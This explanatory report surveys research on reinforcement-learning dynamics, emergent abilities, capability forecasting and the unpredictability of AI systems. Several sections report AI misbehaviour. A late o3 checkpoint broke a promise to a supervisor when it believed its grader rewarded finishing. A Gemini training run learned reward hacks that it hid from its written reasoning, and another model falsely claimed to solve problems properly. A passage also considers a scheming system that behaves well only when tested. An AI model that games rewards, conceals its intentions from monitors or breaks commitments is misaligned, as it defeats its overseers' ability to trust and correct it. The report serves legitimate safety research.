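On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a general way to measure why traits spread. A trait's rate is how often it appears in the model's behaviour, and a training pressure is anything in training that pushes this rate up or down. The framework quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. Its developers checked it on several reinforcement-learning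 pipelines and models.

The replicator equation shows why such a breakdown is useful. In that equation, *s* is the difference in average reward between rollouts with the trait and rollouts without it. Suppose a model tends to double-check its work in the same rollouts where it writes about its grader, the program or person that scores its answers, and that the checking raises its score. Writing about the grader will spread even though it doesn't raise the score itself. A developer who sees only the overall advantage might try to remove the remarks, while one who knows the cause could reward careful checking in rollouts that don't mention the grader, and the remarks would lose their advantage.

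Trait Selection Decomposition also predicts that, for the same total computing, training on more kinds of task will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as working out what the grader wants and providing it. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a trick that works in only one environment starts at 1 per cent and has an advantage of 0.1 per step there. Pleasing the grader starts at 0.01 per cent and has an advantage of only 0.05, but it works everywhere, and practice in one environment carries over to the rest.

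- With 200 steps in a single environment, the trick wins easily. It starts a hundred times as common and also grows faster.
- With 20 steps in each of ten environments, each trick gets only 20 steps of practice, while pleasing the grader gets all 200. It ends up about 30 times as common as the trick in every environment.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. When both axes are logarithmic, the boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. To use such a law on a real model, a developer would have to measure the starting probability, which is difficult when the behaviour is too rare to show up in tests.

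Training that favours general strategies does not necessarily favour reward-seeking, because doing what the developers intended is a general strategy too. Variety should also help that strategy against narrow tricks, and it may well start out more common than reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over it only in tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the developers wanted. On this reasoning, the effect of adding more varied environments depends heavily on how good their graders are.

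### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do as its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. The work was a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, and the method has three steps:

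1. Train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of single quotation marks from the first copy's.

A large positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents must describe two parties who disagree, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may generalize it to everyone else. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It was least reliable for a model trained to please users.

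They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the model's tendency to side with either one changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

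The effect also extended beyond quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it could not finish without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the belief thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A developer who tested the late checkpoint only when it expected a reward for honesty would have been badly misled about its honesty.

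Højmark and colleagues had expected an increase, reasoning that pleasing the grader scores well under almost any reward. They were right about the direction, at least on average, but the theory didn't predict the size of the effect or explain why it was weak in two of the tests. All four checkpoints also came from one run, and another seed might have given a steeper or flatter rise.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to a different model, Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the result. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, as the theory of varied training would suggest, or the invented documents may have changed its beliefs less effectively. The two models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle which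 explanation is right. A better test would train the same model on narrow and varied sets of tasks with equal computing power, using several random seeds for each.

Reinforcement learning did affect a related trait in the Olmo family. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the models' outputs mention that they may be taking a test. The rate was about 1 per cent during pre-training. It rose substantially when the models were trained on worked examples, collapsed during DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. Extending the trend from one stage into the next would have predicted the wrong direction twice, although a forecast within the final stage might have done better.

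### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a case in which training changed a trait in a way that Google's engineers had not intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The case concerns reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

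Over the course of the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

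If the 26 per cent applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the others fell by only about a tenth. An engineer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

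Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had foreseen the effect in March 2025, when they reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that strong training against suspicious reasoning taught a model to hide its intentions while it went on hacking. A related effect can arise even when nobody penalises such thoughts directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour learned to hack but claimed in its reasoning to be solving the problem properly.

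The replicator equation also predicts a shift towards silent hacks. Open and silent hacks can earn the same reward for the solution, but only the open ones are penalised, so the silent ones have an advantage. Silent hacks were also common enough at the start for training to reinforce them straight away. Over the run, the odds that a hack was silent grew about 4.5-fold, from 0.13 to 0.57. If the same pressure had continued for the same length of time again, the odds would have reached about 2.6, and 72 per cent of hacks would have been silent.

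That last figure is extrapolated from only two points, and earlier studies gave no basis for predicting the rate of change in this run. Google's engineers could have estimated it partway through, but only by checking the solutions for hacks and comparing them with the reasoning.

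## Can new abilities be forecast before they appear?

Google's engineers could measure silent reward hacking because their model already did it. Forecasting an ability is harder when no existing model has it. If abilities can appear without warning, a developer may learn only after training that its new model can, for example, break into computer networks.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, many abilities seemed to appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as the computing power used to train them grew many times over, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. Another model family, LaMDA, made a similar jump at 68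 billion parameters.

Forecasts of new abilities can go badly wrong, as they did with the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, so the obstacle had been size.

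Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the power of 20:

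| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all 20 of its tokens are correct, and errors in the tokens are independent. As accuracy per token rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the test score rises only from about 0 to 1 per cent, but it reaches 82 per cent when accuracy per token reaches 99 per cent. Real tokens are not independent, but the curves for GPT-3 had much the same shape.

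When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by counting wrong tokens, the jump in performance became a steady improvement. They also used many more test questions and found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance, though most short tests would have recorded it as zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also made a smoothly improving image classifier seem to acquire a new ability suddenly by giving it credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

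### What the reply leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that some abilities might really appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already called the scoring explanation "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on tests where the model only picks an option. On six tasks, they found that the probability given to the correct answer improved steadily as models grew, even among small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use it to predict the size at which scores would jump.

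Later evidence on finer measures is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they graded the probabilities it assigned to the answers instead of its choices. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) graded probabilities on two large multiple-choice tests and still found a jump once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting the next token, fell below a certain level.

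A smooth measure, such as per-token accuracy, helps a forecaster only if someone knows how it relates to the result that matters. The chance of getting a 20-token answer entirely right is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power. Nobody has such a formula for a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, some of which the attacker can retry. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

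Scores on whole benchmarks tend to change smoothly with model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a re-analysis of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. None of the leaderboards' twelve benchmarks showed a sharp jump. However, a benchmark score averages over many questions, so many small jumps at different model sizes can add up to a smooth curve.

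### Same settings, different abilities

A scaling curve is usually based on one training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they taught models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds per size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and a group that had not.

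As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises from 30 to 45 to 60 per cent over three model sizes. The average score over many seeds then rises from about 31 to 43 to 56 per cent. But someone who trains one model at each size might get scores of 5, 5 and 90 per cent and report a sudden jump. With other seeds, they might get 5, 90 and 5 per cent.

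Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared when the models had three layers. Most runs at that size still failed, so an experimenter who did only one run at each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers to random values and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the models split into a group near zero and a group that did at least as well as guessing. With more than 20 per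 cent, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level with every seed at 10 per cent.

These groups differed mostly in how well they handled the answer format, which is a modest skill. But the models' loss on their training text did not split in the same way. A company that trains its largest model only once therefore depends partly on luck, which may not show in its loss curve. Near the size where an ability first becomes possible, the best available forecast may be a probability that the model will have it. Luck should matter less for much larger models, since they succeed more reliably.

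### Learning where to look

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads let each word draw on earlier words. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word contributes. To complete the sentence "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", a model needs a head that gives most of its weight to "Mary".

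In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced sudden jumps in ability to models learning sparse attention patterns. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. In one task, the model had to complete a string of text that it had already seen once. All ten runs learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

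The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring argument does not explain this jump. At the same point in training, attention heads that had weighted the words almost evenly began to focus on the relevant ones.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the patterns caused the jump. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model then did the task nearly as well as the later one, so it could already do most of the remaining computation and had lacked only the right attention patterns.

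An artificial task helps explain why the change is abrupt. The input was a row of 16 random bits. Each output bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. A network that uses only two of those three bits does no better than guessing, because the third can reverse the answer. The error therefore stays flat until the network learns the whole pattern. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the network learned almost immediately.

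Longer inputs make the search harder. In another task, a fixed rule determined each cell of a row from its neighbours in the previous row, and the rule was equally simple for every row length. Networks learned it smoothly for short rows. As the rows got longer, the networks spent more of training on a plateau, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps.

Even within a single ability, the jump came at different times for different examples. The average over many examples therefore rises more gradually than the score on any one example, which may be why scores on whole benchmarks look smooth. The Pythia experiments cover only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and it is unclear whether complex skills such as planning depend on attention patterns in the same way.

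### An early sign of one ability

If an ability depends on attention patterns, an observer may be able to watch the first of them form. In July 2026, Howe tried this with an ability called induction (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*). When the words "A B" have appeared in a text and "A" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "B". One attention head, the precursor, must first register which word came before each word. Another head can then find the word that followed the earlier "A" and copy it.

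Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's rule gave an alarm when the precursor reached a fixed strength. The models acquired induction in almost the same order as their alarms (rank correlation 0.977). The median alarm came 975 steps before the model acquired induction, or about 15 per cent of the training needed to acquire it.

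A rule based on the training loss ranked the seeds equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the jump was already starting. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a forecast is useful, because a rule can score well by detecting a jump that has already begun.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten had no repeated text in their training data, and five had only one layer, which is too few. None triggered the alarm.

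Howe then fixed the rule, with a forecast window 300 steps wide, and pre-registered it by recording it publicly before training any new models. The window was designed to include the point at which the ability appeared in 90% of runs. It did so in all 10 runs of a wider network trained with less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

Next, Howe tried to break the rule with a new language in which the previous word helped to predict the next one even without repetition, so the precursor was useful even without induction. Howe trained ten models on this language while preventing them from acquiring induction, and all ten triggered false alarms. Howe then changed the rule to require a second sign at the same moment, a slight improvement in the model's ability to copy repeated text. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten normal runs,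 it ranked the seeds perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The lead also did not stay fixed at 975 steps. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. But across 80 runs the alarm came at a similar fraction of the way to the ability, about 84 per cent, though nobody knows why this fraction is so stable. Multiplying the step of the alarm by 1.19 therefore gives a reasonable forecast. For an alarm at step 5,000, this predicts the ability at about step 5,950, with a window from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe pre-registered this version too, and it was right in all five new runs.

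These tests are unusually careful but small. The right version of the rule produced no false alarms in 33 blocked models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. Howe worked alone and kept the pre-registrations in a personal repository instead of filing them with a third party. In published checkpoints from three families of larger models, the precursor came before the ability, but those checkpoints include too few runs with different seeds to test the timing.

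The method's main limit is that it needs a known precursor. Researchers worked out the mechanism of induction years ago, but nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that worry people. Howe also tried an indicator that required no knowledge of the mechanism, in small networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general rule. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then failed its pre-registered test because it had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training.

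### How accurate are forecasts for large models?

For large models, forecasters mostly predict scores on existing benchmarks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well the best models can do with a given amount of pre-training computing power. Using about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks, meant to lie above the scores of 98 per cent of models, then checked it against models from the following months.

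On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve that is far too high would have 100 per cent of models below it and also miss by only 2 points. Averaged over all six, the error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a forecast that ignored computing power. On hard mathematics problems, the newer models repeatedly scored above the curve, presumably because training methods had improved. The checks also stayed within the range of computing power covered by the earlier models, so they do not show how well the curve would predict a model larger than any before it.

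It is hard to forecast progress from a score near zero. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of progress by giving a model an expert's written solution and recording how well it predicted each next token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the expert's steps. They calculated 80 candidate measures from these predictions and chose one for each benchmark using the part of training already completed.

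Patel and colleagues tested their method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. From the first 80,000 steps of its pre-training, they predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their forecasts missed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. The new method was almost exact on one broad test of knowledge but missed by 6.9 points on a science test, where the forecast from computing power was exact. These results come from one model and from fairly easy tests. The researchers showed that their measures also follow smooth curves on harder reasoning problems, but they did not forecast the final scores on those problems.

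Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *SuperValid*. They wrote new texts about the concepts behind a group of benchmarks and measured models' loss on those texts. A curve relating this loss to benchmark scores had a typical error of about 4 percentage points across many kinds of model. The curve was fitted to known scores, so a forecast made in advance would probably be less accurate.

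Developers would save the most money if they could learn about large models from very small ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that pre-training loss already falls smoothly with size in models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. The team saw no pattern when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so earlier researchers may have blamed small size for the effects of poor tuning.

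Well-tuned small models predicted the loss of models roughly ten times as large, but forecasts for even larger models diverged. Those forecasts depend on the curve's floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became, and small models' losses are too far above the floor to show where it is. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves were similar near the data but had very different floors.

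Predicting the loss is also not enough to predict abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably with scale. They argue that developers who only want to compare designs can avoid this problem, because models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same. Their checks support this for a few easy tests. But Zhao's retrained Qwen models also used the same data, and their abilities fell into two groups even though their losses formed a single cluster. Models with equal loss may therefore have similar abilities on average but still differ in an ability that is just becoming possible.

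### Flat scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also have long plateaus because a model learns little from tasks it almost always fails. In one common method, the model attempts each task several times and learns by comparing the rewards. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that task. With 16 attempts per task and a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, so the model can learn from only about 1.6 per cent of tasks. That share rises to about 15 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to about 81 per cent at 10 per cent.

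Success therefore speeds up further learning, as it does for the two-button learner. If that learner starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of pressing the better button, it needs on average about 1,130 presses to reach 1 per cent, another 120 to reach 10 per cent, and only 33 more to reach 90 per cent. A chart of its progress would be almost flat for the first 97 per cent of those presses and then nearly vertical.

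Practice on easy tasks can help a language model with harder ones, so its plateau on the harder ones may be much shorter. Baherwani's and Howe's experiments trained models to predict text and do not test this explanation. If tasks differ in difficulty, scores on them will start rising rapidly at different times, and the average score can rise smoothly, as in Khatri's long runs.

Developers can shorten the plateau by starting with easier tasks, giving partial credit, or allowing more attempts per task. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 256 attempts per task will produce at least one success to learn from on about 23 per cent of tasks, but each task will take 16 times as much computing as it would with 16 attempts.

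Researchers can also detect progress during the plateau if they test with enough attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes, and repeating the test would reveal a rise to 0.3 per cent long before the score on an ordinary test changed.

Predicting when the jump will happen is harder. The two-button learner takes about 840 presses to raise its success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, then only about 450 more to reach 90 per cent. An observer who assumed that the rate would keep tripling every 840 presses would have predicted more than 4,000.

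## Do more capable systems become harder to predict action by action?

Someone who knows what a model can do may still be unable to predict what it will do next, and prediction may get harder as models improve. "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes," Ilya Sutskever told NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. According to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, a system working through millions of options can reach a conclusion that isn't obvious to anyone else. The examples were the best chess programs, which are unpredictable to the best human players, and the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol and went on to defeat him in the match.

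### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

There is a simple argument that a stronger player must be hard to predict. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this uncertainty about a more capable agent's actions *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a greater-than-human intelligence and was told by an editor that nobody could.

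Yudkowsky's idea also includes a point that Sutskever's remark leaves out, that an observer becomes surer of the result as a player gets stronger, even while becoming less sure of the moves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent on average, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score about 99 per cent. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would play to win and was good at it.

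In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, and would expect the same if the trip began in another part of town, because the driver would correct for the different starting point. The logistic map forecaster, by contrast, needed the exact starting value and still soon lost track.

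One reader replied that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat does the same. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Predictable results therefore require a system that keeps correcting towards a known target and has enough power to reach it, but they don't require great intelligence.

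The argument about moves rules out only perfect prediction by an unaided person who plays worse than the machine. Someone with a copy of the program and enough time can find its next move by running it. In a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

Greater ability can even make single actions easier to predict. A good pupil asked for 17 times 24 will answer 408, while a weak pupil's answer is hard to guess. A more capable system is more likely to take the right action, so an observer who can work out that action can better predict what the system will do. Capability makes actions harder to predict only when the observer can't work out the right action.

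### Does alignment get harder as intelligence grows?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion about alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Their argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent agent needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and a more intelligent agent has a more accurate one.
2. To predict the agent's actions, an observer would have to reproduce that model, which a less intelligent observer cannot do.
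3. Aligning an agent requires predicting its actions or its goals, and what it values depends on its model too.
4. Alignment therefore gets harder as intelligence grows, and exact prediction eventually becomes impossible.

Step 2 equates knowledge of the world with knowledge of the agent. The airport passenger knows the city much less well than the driver does, but knows enough about the driver to predict where the trip will end. Even a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

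Step 3 uses "values" to mean both value functions and goals. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. That estimate depends on the agent's model of the world, but a goal need not. For example, few people could reproduce Kasparov's judgement of a difficult chess position, but everyone knew that he wanted to win.

Part of the argument is still correct. A more capable system does more damage if its goal is slightly wrong. Wiener's bottle plant, for example, would have gone bankrupt sooner if it had been more efficient. People therefore need to know a more capable system's goals more accurately, even if those goals are no harder to discover.

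A language model's goals are already hard to discover, because developers have nothing like the rules of chess, which specify the player's goal. For example, whether the late checkpoint of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. An observer who did not know how much the grader mattered to the model could not have predicted whether it would keep the promise, however capable the model was. Predicting results with confidence requires knowing the system's traits, and Yudkowsky assumes that knowledge in his chess example.

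### Surprise without skill

A system can also be unpredictable because it is erratic. Yudkowsky imagines a chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason the observer missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

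Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that even an AI system that is less competent than people overall may surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think about. How often a system surprises people is therefore a poor measure of its ability.

Language models can be erratic, meaning that they may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of answers wrong on a test of 100 questions. One is consistent and fails the same 20 questions every time. The other is erratic and has a 20 per cent chance of failing any question on any attempt. After a few trial runs, an observer can predict which questions the consistent model will fail, but only how many the erratic model will fail (20, give or take four).

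Statisticians separate these kinds of error into bias and variance. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. On each question, the bias is the model's average score, and the variance measures how much single attempts scatter around that average. The average squared error is then bias² + variance:

| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
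| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance as a share of error | 0% | 80% |

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the share in the last row "error-incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently, which would appear as variance.

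The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, each with a new random seed. On the science and general knowledge tests they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those tests includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in word choice. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions used the logarithms of probabilities instead of squares, but other versions gave similar results.

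### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting. To check whether this was only because models reason for longer about hard questions and are more erratic on them, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer group were more inconsistent. The same happened in software repair when the model took more actions than usual.

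*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because nobody assigned the argument lengths at random.

When the experimenters instead increased the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, rather than a cause of its inconsistency. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Sutskever's remark.

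Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general knowledge questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small transformers of various sizes learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

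Averaging helped, as it does with rollouts. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. For the erratic model in the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and leave bias² at 0.04, while the consistent model would gain nothing. But averaging works only if the system can try again from the same point, and an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email usually can't.

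### What the share leaves out

The paper drew several public objections. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*, LessWrong user RobertM pointed out that variance can make up a large share of a model's error even when that error is very small. The share can also rise while a model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a new model cuts bias² from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although its total error has fallen by three quarters. The relevant measure for predicting its next answer is the variance itself, which has fallen by more than half.

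RobertM also thought that the paper and its publicity overstated the results on model size. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that two of three kinds of evidence showed incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. These were the artificial task and a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The survey measures opinions, so it is weak evidence of how a model's errors change with size. Sohl-Dickstein's defence of the result on reasoning length is stronger, since that pattern appeared in all the experiments.

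Commenters also objected that variation isn't always a fault. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look erratic by this measure. They added that harder tasks produce more ordinary mistakes, so the share of error that comes from variance would rise with difficulty even if a model's goals stayed the same. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A co-author of the hot mess paper agreed in the discussion that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

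The disagreement matters most for deception. Sohl-Dickstein says that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the tests catch it, but a system that behaved well whenever it was being measured would add no error of either kind. Its remaining errors could be genuine mistakes, which would make it look incoherent but harmless.

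Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not test badly chosen rewards, because the goal of training in their tasks matched what people wanted. When a reward is badly chosen, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. They also did not investigate why inconsistency grows with longer reasoning. The study is therefore decent evidence that 2025 models often failed inconsistently on hard tasks, but weak evidence about the goals of much more capable systems.

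### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Questions that people find easy are a cleaner test of inconsistency, because an observer knows the right answer and a surprising one can't be a better answer that the observer missed. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

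The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on it.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its errors evenly and at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

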